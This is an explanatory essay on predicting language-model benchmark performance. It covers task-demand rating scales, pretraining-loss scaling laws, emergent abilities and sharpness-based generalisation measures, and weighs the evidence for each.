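If every model in a sample reads English perfectly, reading explains none of the differences between their scores, so factor analysis will not find a reading factor, even though every model would fail without this ability. Adding models that read badly may produce a reading factor and may change the older models' factor scores, although those models have not changed. In a 2026 post promoting its method, the ADeLe Team says earlier studies disagree about how many abilities there are mainly because they used changing samples of models and narrow sets of benchmarks.

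Llama's score of 4.3 depends only on the ratings of the questions and Llama's own answers, so releasing a stronger model doesn't change it. Psychologists rarely measure people this way because they can't ask one person 16,000 questions.

The result still depends on the questions. The filter removes questions with a higher demand on another scale but keeps those with an equal demand. If nearly every question at level 4 for natural science were also at level 4 for logical reasoning, the curve for natural science would partly measure reasoning. The supplement acknowledges this problem, which gets worse as fewer questions mainly test one ability.

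The highest ability scores also depend on an assumption that every model would score zero at level 20. Zhou and colleagues use this assumption to extend the models' curves because the questions stop at level 5+, and some models have abilities well above 5, since they still get more than half of the hardest questions right. The assumed point has as much weight as all the real data combined, so an ability score of 7 is much less certain than a score of 4.

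### What the profiles revealed about benchmarks

A benchmark's demand profile shows how many of its questions fall at each level of each scale. Zhou and colleagues used these profiles to look for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions cover only a narrow range of the ability its designers wanted to measure, and it lacks specificity if they also depend heavily on other abilities.

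Many benchmarks have at least one of these faults. For example, a benchmark based on Chinese civil service exams is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on most of the other scales. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a few levels of difficulty.

The ADeLe Team gives 14 of the benchmarks a validity score. It lists the abilities that a benchmark claims to measure and the abilities that it does measure, then calculates the percentage of all these abilities that are on both lists. SciBench, a collection of science problems, scores highest with 40%, and nine of the 14 score 0%. This standard is harsh, because a physics exam will nearly always require some mathematics, which would lower its score even if it tested physics well.

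The profiles are more useful for explaining conflicting claims about whether language models can reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, gets almost everything right on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, but gets 62% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13% on the hard half. GSM8K requires only low levels of reasoning, while most of the hard OlymMATH problems are around level 4, so someone could cite the first score to show that the model can reason and the last to show that it can't. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that AI can reason, "but only to a point".

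A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily require more reasoning. Developers often cite scores on GPQA Diamond, the harder part of a set of science questions, as evidence of reasoning. According to the supplement, the Diamond questions are harder than the full set mainly because they require more knowledge, and they require, if anything, slightly less reasoning.

The supplement gives a similar explanation for *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper reporting that reasoning models fail at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles get large enough. Adding discs mainly increases volume. Three discs take 7 moves and ten discs take 1,023. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the three-disc puzzle 99% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle only 36% of the time.

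This explanation depends on what we count as reasoning. One could argue that applying a simple rule a thousand times without a mistake is part of reasoning well. The scales define this as volume, so they can show why the model fails but not whether the failure counts against its reasoning.

### What the profiles revealed about models

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, from OpenAI's Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to its o1, which got 84%. Larger models knew more, but the gains had become small by the largest sizes. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as we would expect, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. (The last result is based on only about 340 questions.)

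These patterns bear on the last of the four tests, which is whether we can use a construct to predict how scores will change when somebody changes it. If reasoning training improves some abilities and increasing model size improves others, a developer could predict which benchmarks each change would help. But most of the comparisons are between models that differ in several ways. Training only one of two identical copies of a model to reason would be a cleaner test.

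### Predicting individual answers

Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with random forests rather than the formula above. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one for each of the 15 models to estimate, from a question's 19 numbers, the chance that the model would answer correctly.

They compared this with two predictors that used the text of the question instead. One was a random forest that used GloVe embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success.

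The table shows each predictor's AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chances and the actual success rates. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

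| Questions from | 19 demands | GloVe | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demands were about as informative as the fine-tuned model, and the chances predicted from them were more accurate. The demands' advantage grew when the researchers left whole benchmarks out of training. GloVe then did worse than guessing, probably because it had learned features of the training benchmarks that were misleading on new ones.

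The score on a twenty-first benchmark can be predicted by averaging the predicted chances of a correct answer over all its questions, so calibration matters more than AUROC for this purpose. A calibration error of 0.04 is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee a good forecast for every benchmark, because a predictor can overestimate the score on one and underestimate it on another.

The predictions were also worse for the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1, and the fine-tuned Llama predicted o1's results almost as well. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the collection has too few very hard questions, so o1's failures are rare and hard to learn from.

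### How much comes from the stronger reader

The comparison between the demands and the fine-tuned small Llama is not quite fair, because GPT-4o produced the demands from every question and is a much stronger model. The demands might have predicted better partly because GPT-4o processed the questions more accurately.

This can be checked in the published supplement, which repeats the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B rating the questions. The AUROC of the demand-based predictions drops to 0.80 on familiar tasks, 0.76 on new tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. So when both methods use the same small model to read the questions, fine-tuning is better on familiar and new tasks, and the demands are only slightly better on new benchmarks (0.71 against 0.69). The demand-based predictions are still better calibrated in all three cases.

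This weakens the claim that the scales predict better because they capture what tasks really have in common, but the scales are still useful. If someone has a strong model, asking it to fill in a rubric takes much less compute than fine-tuning it, and the resulting numbers are easier to understand.

### How much comes from difficulty alone

The 18 scales might predict success only because hard questions get high ratings on many of them. In that case, a single rating of difficulty would do just as well. The supplement tests this by asking GPT-4o how difficult each question is from 1 to 5, and training a random forest on the answer. It also tests smaller sets of the original ratings:

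| Input to the forest | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The best six | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Zhou and colleagues can fairly say that difficulty alone is not enough on familiar and new tasks, where the single difficulty rating does 0.11 worse. On new benchmarks, which matter most for the thesis, the gap is only 0.05. For the two largest DeepSeek models in the study, the single rating did slightly better than the results the preprint reports for all 19 numbers. The single rating also did about as well as the fine-tuned Llama on new benchmarks, which is further evidence that a strong reader provides much of the benefit.

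The second row better supports the idea that a few quantities are enough, since six numbers do almost as well as 19 on new benchmarks. But the researchers chose those six for their importance in predicting the same collection of questions. They also found that the most important scales differ between families of models, and they warn against dropping the rest. The most important scale was the demand for knowing what one does and doesn't know. GPT-4o may well give a high rating on this scale to any question that looks hard, so the scale could partly measure general difficulty.

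### Combinations of demands

A question may be much harder than you would expect from each of its demands separately. A model might know enough chemistry for one question and be good enough at algebra for another, but fail when it has to use both at once. A random forest can learn such combinations, but logistic regression, which adds up the demands with fixed weights, can't unless someone includes them by hand. Logistic regression's AUROC is 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks, both about 0.04 lower than the random forest's, so combinations, or at least nonlinear effects, seem to matter, though not very much.

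A more serious problem for the thesis is that the random forests don't use the 18 abilities. Each forest learns directly from thousands of a single model's answers, so the whole forest describes the model, rather than the short list of quantities that the thesis requires.

The simple formula in the supplement is much closer to the thesis, because it uses only the model's abilities and the question's demands. Its AUROC is 0.76 at best, only a little better than the 0.73 for a single difficulty rating, even though it was tested on questions from the same collection that the researchers used to estimate the abilities. The formula was at a disadvantage because, unlike the forests, it was not fitted to each model's answers, and a better way of combining the abilities might do much better. But so far the good predictions are evidence that the demands describe questions usefully, and only weak evidence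 that the 18 abilities describe models well.

### Scales borrowed from people

The scales come mostly from research on human psychology, with some influence from studies of animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues left out some human abilities, such as working memory and processing speed, because they thought these reveal little about AI systems. The levels also refer to people, and what is hard for people may not be hard for language models. Zhou and colleagues note that models can solve college mathematics problems and then fail at basic arithmetic.

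The levels are sometimes doubtful even as measures of what people find hard. The preprint suggests that the Sally–Anne task may be at level 4 for understanding other minds, which implies that only about one person in 10,000 could do it. The task is to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, not where Anne moved it while Sally was away. Most five-year-olds can do this.

The spatial reasoning scale may not work for models. Among the questions on which spatial reasoning was the highest demand, models did not do worse at higher levels, but on all the other scales they did. The supplement attributes this to a shortage of suitable questions, which is plausible because there were only about 620.

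Zhou and colleagues' main reply is that a scale should be judged by its predictions. They also tried two other sets of categories, including Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. Both got an AUROC of only 0.66 on familiar tasks. But both lists are much shorter, so the test doesn't show that the 18 scales are better than another list of about 18.

The ADeLe Team now says that the initial choice of categories is "not that relevant" as long as researchers then build predictive models and select the dimensions that work. This is a good answer to the worry that the scales are too human. But if many different lists of categories would predict about equally well, good predictions are not much evidence that AI models have these particular abilities. Prediction alone also can't show whether a human test measures the same thing in an AI model.

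### A language model as the annotator

GPT-4o was both the annotator and one of the 15 models in the study, so it might have rated the questions it tended to get wrong as more demanding. This would make its results look more predictable than they are. GPT-4o was the most predictable model, but this was still true when DeepSeek-V3 or the small Llama did the rating, so GPT-4o's role as annotator can't be the whole explanation.

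The supplement reports other reassuring checks. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus nearly as well as GPT-4o did, and using its ratings instead gave almost the same predictions. Shuffling the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions barely changed GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o's disagreements with people also had little overall relation to which questions it failed.

Some disagreements were still large. For one multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, the human consensus was that it needed no applied science, while GPT-4o rated this demand at 4. People and language models could also agree on a wrong rating, since neither can determine with certainty what another model needs to answer a question.

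### Extending the scales

The published supplement adds ratings of more benchmarks and tests of other annotators, but covers the same 15 models as the preprint. The strongest, o1, dates from 2024. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would split the current 5+ category into levels 5 to 10+ and leave the lower levels unchanged, so that old and new results stay comparable. The ADeLe Team has also called for versions that cover images and robots.

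Harder questions are the most urgent of these additions. If a model gets nearly everything right, its success curve barely drops over the range of difficulty the questions cover, so the assumption about level 20 would largely determine its estimated abilities. However, raters may find it harder to judge questions that hardly anyone can answer, and GPT-4o may not be strong enough to rate them.

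## Pretraining loss as a predictor of scores

Researchers can measure pretraining loss without any benchmark questions. They run a language model on ordinary text and record the probability p it gives to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). The loss on a token is −ln p, which is 0.69 if p is 50% and 2.30 if p is 10%. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text.

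Pretraining loss looks more like a quantity in physics than any other candidate for Q_m. Developers can measure it without writing a test of ability, and it follows a law that lets them estimate a model's loss before training it.

### The law

The best-known version of the law comes from an experiment with more than 400 models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to their losses:

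**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The fitted value is 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that a model has because of its limited size. The fit gives A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fit gives B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

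Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Here is what the formula gives for two models that took about the same amount of computation:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

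Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the data term. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore predicted that a model a quarter of its size would outperform it if trained on over four times as much text, and they trained Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of a separate collection of text and scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points higher than Gopher. Chinchilla's training also used a slightly better algorithm for adjusting the parameters, which may account for some of the improvement.

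The general form of this law is better established than its constants. An earlier law from 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They attribute the difference partly to the earlier researchers' use of one learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, others have also found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

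But Hoffmann and colleagues' own methods give different amounts. For a model with 67 billion parameters, one method gives 1.7 trillion tokens and the fitted formula gives 4.1 trillion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant only if α and β are nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model with more training, since it is cheaper to run.

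### From loss to score

A developer predicts a benchmark score in two steps. The first uses the law to predict the loss from the model's planned size and amount of training text. The second uses a curve, fitted to existing models, to convert that loss to a score. In terms of the thesis, Q_m is a single number, the loss, and f_b is the curve used in the second step.

The second step, from loss to score, needs its own evidence. The formula gives Gopher and Chinchilla losses that differ by only 0.06, yet their MMLU scores differ by more than 7 points, so a small error in the predicted loss could produce a large error in the predicted score.

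Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this step in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training their own models. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture of English and Chinese. They tested each model about every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets, which included trivia, reading comprehension and arithmetic word problems.

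Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99. On the other four, which were MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2. After that they improved. Du and colleagues describe such a dataset with a curve that has two parts:

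score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and f(L) rises as the loss L falls.

If every model trains on the same amount of text, a threshold in loss will look like a threshold in size. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and the threshold of 2.2 come from teams that used different text, but they can be combined as an illustration. If both applied to the same models, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.5 billion parameters to get below 2.2, and one trained on 100 billion tokens would need about 8.9 billion. This would explain how a small model trained on more text can have an ability that a larger one lacks. Du and colleagues mention that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters can beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU, though LLaMA's developers had also filtered their data better.

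Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each on up to 500 billion tokens. Their results fell on the same curves, which is reassuring because repeated tests of one model during training aren't independent. But all 28 scored close to chance on the four harder datasets, so the evidence for the threshold comes from only three training runs on the same text.

The threshold also limits forecasting. A researcher whose models all have losses above 2.2 sees a flat line at 25% on MMLU and can't tell at what loss it will end. She can't fit the curve until she has a model below the threshold.

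### Loss as compression

Du and colleagues used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, for all their models. Losses from different tokenizers aren't comparable. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 per token with tokens that average four characters, and model B has a loss of 1.8 per token with tokens that average three. Per character, A's loss is 0.50 and B's is 0.60, so A predicts text better.

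Dividing these figures by ln 2, about 0.693, gives 0.72 bits per character for A and 0.87 for B. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) splits bits per character into the same two factors, the loss per token and a term for the tokenizer. Bits per character also measure how well a model could compress a file. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, a program can use that probability to store the token in three bits, and a higher probability requires fewer bits.

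In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used bits per character to compare 31 models from different organisations. They measured how well each model compressed web pages, code and mathematics papers that were too recent for most of the models to have trained on, and compared the results with the model's scores on 12 benchmarks. The average score had a correlation of −0.93 with average bits per character, and scores typically fell about 3 points from a straight line. Two models with unusual designs fitted the line for coding as well as the others did.

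This is a strong result for a measure that involves no questions, but the overall figure rests on at most 19 models, because Huang and colleagues tested code models only on code and mathematical models only on mathematics. A straight line also can't continue past a score of 100%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which the models already averaged over 80%, the correlation was weaker, at −0.88. Huang and colleagues also excluded weak models, so their results don't show what happens before a threshold like the one that Du and colleagues found.

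How well loss predicts scores also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Loss on mathematics papers predicted mathematics scores much better than loss on web pages did. For MMLU, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. When models solved word problems by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone.

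A model seems to have several losses, one for each kind of text, and models don't always rank in the same order on each. Chinchilla had a lower loss than an older model, Jurassic-1, on most of the text Hoffmann and colleagues tried, but a higher loss on mathematics problems and chat logs. Using several losses makes Q longer, which may be acceptable. But researchers might keep choosing text closer to the benchmark until they are measuring loss on something very like the benchmark itself. The prediction would then be accurate, but it would fail the first of the four tests.

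Huang and colleagues found that departures from the line can be a useful sign that a model was trained on benchmark questions. Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression implied, and a separate check of the probabilities they gave to benchmark questions suggested that some of the questions were in their training data. The researchers left these models out of the mathematics correlation, which seems justified, although it also makes the correlation look stronger. DeepSeek's code models also scored above the line, but nobody could check whether the cause was the same.

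### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The idea of a threshold is older than Du and colleagues' experiment. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters failed at it, as did LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion.

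The arithmetic that makes an exercise of ten sums harder than a single sum offers another explanation. If an answer is ten tokens long and all ten must be right, the chance of a correct answer is the chance per token to the power of ten, assuming that the tokens are independent of each other:

| Chance per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
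| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 hardly affects the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the score from 35% to 60%. A model could improve steadily on each token and still appear to acquire the ability suddenly.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most emergent abilities, which appear as sudden jumps in score as models grow, result from how answers are scored. They tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct string of digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump disappeared and scores improved steadily with model size.

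A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, so a small test can make a model that rarely succeeds look like one that never does. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested models on more questions and found that even the smallest did better than chance. It also found that in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the correct one.

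Wei replied that only the exact answer matters in arithmetic. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that we should ask whether a scoring rule reflects real mastery of a task, as well as what shape of curve it produces. This is a fair point about what to value, but the ability is still predictable. A researcher who cares only about perfect answers can measure accuracy per token in small models, extrapolate it to a larger one, and raise it to the tenth power to estimate how often that model will get a ten-token answer exactly right.

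Other objections are more serious. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict when a metric will improve abruptly. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even when the answer takes one step or the metric is continuous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that discontinuities remain in some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

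Du and colleagues' results support Tamkin. An MMLU answer is a single choice, so the calculation with ten tokens can't explain why scores stay flat until the loss reaches 2.2. Du and colleagues also tried two continuous measures. The first, the probability of the correct answer, stayed near chance until the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a 25% chance (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75). The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at choosing right ones.

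The calculation therefore seems to explain sudden improvements on long answers well, but it leaves those on multiple-choice questions unexplained.

### Wrong options

A later paper by an overlapping team, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), looks at multiple-choice questions more closely. It tracks results on individual questions as training computation increases, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks.

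"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" compares several ways of scoring a model's answers. The first is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. Only 40% had a correlation that high after the probability of the correct answer was divided by the total for all the options on offer. Converting the result into right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

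The probabilities of the wrong options also change as models get larger. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.01, with less for the rest. A larger model gives them 0.10 and 0.15. The correct answer has become five times as probable, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score on this question, a researcher has to predict the wrong answer's probability as well.

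This may help explain the flat part of Du and colleagues' curve. As a model learns what a plausible answer looks like, it could give increasing probability to both the correct answer and the wrong ones. Its choices would improve only once the correct answer became the most probable.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to increase together, so it may be possible to find a law for the wrong options too. But at any given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out when averaged over many questions. That may be true in theory, but Du and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between loss and the average score on RACE, which is also multiple-choice, so a benchmark average can be much more regular than the individual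 questions in it.

### Equal loss, different performance

Two models with the same pretraining loss don't always do equally well. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found three ways to produce such differences. They generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained small models almost to that loss. Then they tested how well each model could learn a classification task.

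1. They continued training after the loss had stopped falling, and performance on the later tasks kept improving.
2. They compared models of different sizes with almost the same loss, and the larger ones did better.
3. They trained some models with an extra objective, designed to damage later performance without raising the loss. These models did worse than ordinary ones.

Among models with the same loss, later performance was closely related to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. So two models can predict text equally well but differ in something that affects what they learn next.

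Du and colleagues reply that large language models are still far from their lowest possible loss. They also test models on questions directly, without first training them on the task. Both differences are real, and they make Liu and colleagues' result weaker evidence against Du and colleagues' curves. But developers train their models further before releasing them, so in that respect Liu and colleagues' experiment is closer to how companies produce finished systems.

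*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked the second step against existing results and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The 39% figure slightly understates how well loss predicts scores, because a curve with a threshold would also fail a test for straight lines. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists studies with less regular trends, in which performance fell as models grew, or fell and then recovered.

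Changes to the training data do the most to undermine pretraining loss as a predictor of scores. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data. The model's scores on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU rose by over 10 points, but its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without options, didn't change. No single loss could predict both results, since a change in loss that raised MMLU scores that much should have raised TriviaQA scores too.

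*Small-Scale Experiments* reports a 2025 study in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same loss had the same capability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. This seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose models had trained on different data. But their measure could reflect some of those differences, because they tested every model on the same new text and matched that text to the skill. For example, a model trained on more code would compress new code better.

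### Training after pretraining

Pretraining loss describes a base model, the model that exists at the end of pretraining. Most people use a model that has been trained further. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts problems and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable, whether or not they resemble ordinary text.

A developer can make many finished systems from one base model. They all share its pretraining loss, but one may have learned to reason at length and another to chat politely, so they will get quite different scores on a mathematics benchmark. Pretraining loss alone cannot predict that difference.

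Measuring the finished system's loss on ordinary text instead may not work, because this loss might rise while the system gets better at mathematics. A model that has learned to write out a long calculation before answering may give a low probability to the brief answer that usually appears on a web page. Huang and colleagues used only base models for this reason, arguing that a fine-tuned model no longer predicts arbitrary text, only responses to queries. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that training models to follow instructions can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K, two of the datasets with a threshold.

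Huang and colleagues thought this limitation was tolerable because people commonly believed that a model acquires most of its intelligence in pretraining. That belief is harder to defend now than it was in early 2024. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, and a developer can add this training without repeating pretraining.

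There are several partial remedies. Huang and colleagues suggest using a base model's compression to predict the scores of systems built from it, and cite early evidence that this works for mathematics in LLaMA models. It could work well if a developer gave every base model the same further training. Du and colleagues propose measuring every model's loss on the same public text, correcting for the tokenizer. This would make base models easier to compare, but wouldn't capture what later training adds. Flatness might help predict how much a base model will gain from further training, though Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from small models and mostly artificial tasks.

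A more complete theory would probably need a second quantity for the training that follows pretraining. The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, but like parameter count, it is only a design setting. Two companies could use the same amount of computation on different problems and get very different models.

### How loss does on the four tests

Loss passes the first test as long as the text isn't too similar to the benchmark. It is more informative than parameter count, which also passes but doesn't change during training.

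On the second test, loss can predict a new base model's score on a benchmark if earlier models with the same training data have been scored on it. For a benchmark with no scores yet, we would have a value for Q_m but no curve f_b. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. Observational scaling laws also need the curve, and they lack the first advantage of loss because they start from benchmark scores.

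On the third test, pretraining loss predicts scores quite well for new model sizes and some new designs, but the prediction can fail when the training data changes. Two systems built from the same base model also share the same pretraining loss, so it can't predict differences between their scores.

Loss has both its best result and its clearest failure on the fourth test. Developers can predictably lower the loss by adding parameters or text, and scores usually rise as expected. But they can also raise a score without lowering the loss, by continuing to train a model that has converged or by rewarding it for correct answers. Loss is therefore at most one of the causes of a score. It is most useful to a developer who makes a larger model with the same data and training methods, and much less useful to a buyer choosing between finished systems from different companies.

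## Quantities measured inside the network

Researchers calculate pretraining loss from a model's outputs, so it describes how well the model predicts text without explaining why. Physicists eventually explained temperature by finding that, in a gas, it reflects the average energy of the moving molecules, which is why a hotter gas presses harder on its container. The counterpart for a neural network would be a quantity that can be calculated from its parameters (also called weights) and predicts how well it performs.

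Such a quantity would easily pass the first of the four tests, because measuring it would take no benchmark questions and perhaps no text at all. AI researchers also have an advantage over physicists, who couldn't watch individual molecules. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out that AI researchers can record every weight in a network and every step of its training. The difficulty is that billions of weights interact in complicated ways.

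### Networks that fit their training data

Most of the evidence comes from research on an older problem, which is that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new data. For example, networks can memorise photographs with randomly assigned labels, which teaches them nothing about other photographs, but similar networks do well on new photographs if the labels are correct. The generalisation gap is a network's error rate on new data minus its error rate on the training data.

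Statisticians traditionally expected this gap to grow with the number of parameters, but in neural networks it often shrinks. Researchers therefore proposed many other measures of a network's complexity, hoping to find one that was low whenever the gap was small.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of these proposals. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and stopped each one at about the same very low training loss. Then they calculated 40 measures and checked whether networks with higher values had larger generalization gaps.

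Many measures based on the size of the weights tended to put networks in the wrong order. One of these, taken from a proven upper limit on the gap, multiplies together how far each layer can stretch its input. It put about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. The best measures were versions of sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Sharpness is the opposite of the flatness that Liu and colleagues measured. One version put about 74% of pairs in the right order.

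A good correlation can be misleading if one setting produces it. Jiang and colleagues consider a hypothetical measure that ranks networks only by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. In their data, this measure would have a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap, almost as high as the best of the measures based on the size of the weights. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The hypothetical measure's correlation fell to 0.11, while that of the best version of sharpness stayed at about 0.5.

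Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's results across experiments. A measure that is always right in nine experiments and always wrong in the tenth averages 90%, but in the tenth it does worse than a coin toss. They tested 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks, grouped by the exact change between the two, such as from three layers to four. Every measure always got the effect of at least one change backwards. One measure of flatness did well when the depth went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five.

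This standard is severe, since a useful law can have exceptions. Dziugaite and colleagues accept this and mainly want researchers to find out where each measure works. Most of the measures reliably predicted the effect of adding training data, but researchers already know without a complexity measure that more data usually helps.

### Sharpness and rescaling

Sharpness is an appealing measure because new data differ slightly from the training data, so the weights that best fit the new data will also differ slightly. If small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, this difference should do little harm.

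The main objection needs only a network with two weights. For a positive input x, its output is w₁w₂x. If the right output for x = 1 is 1, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². Here is what happens when we add 0.1 to the second weight:

- With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, the loss rises from 0 to (1 × 1.1 − 1)² = 0.01.
- With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the loss rises from 0 to (10 × 0.2 − 1)² = 1.

Before the change, both networks give the same output for every input, so they must do equally well on new data. But the second is a hundred times sharper in this direction. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves that rescaling the weights of a common type of network in this way can make it as sharp as we like without changing what it does.

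One reply is that ordinary training doesn't produce such lopsided weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes an experiment that rescaled a network midway through training. Sharpness spiked, but further training soon brought the network back to nearly the same function. So sharpness might still be useful for comparing networks trained in the usual way.

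Another reply is to change each weight by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Raising w₂ by 10% increases the loss to 0.01 in both of our networks, so the objection no longer applies. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested this version in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). Among 56 transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to classify images, the correlation between sharpness measured this way and error on new images was close to zero or negative. In several experiments, sharper networks did better on images of an unfamiliar kind.

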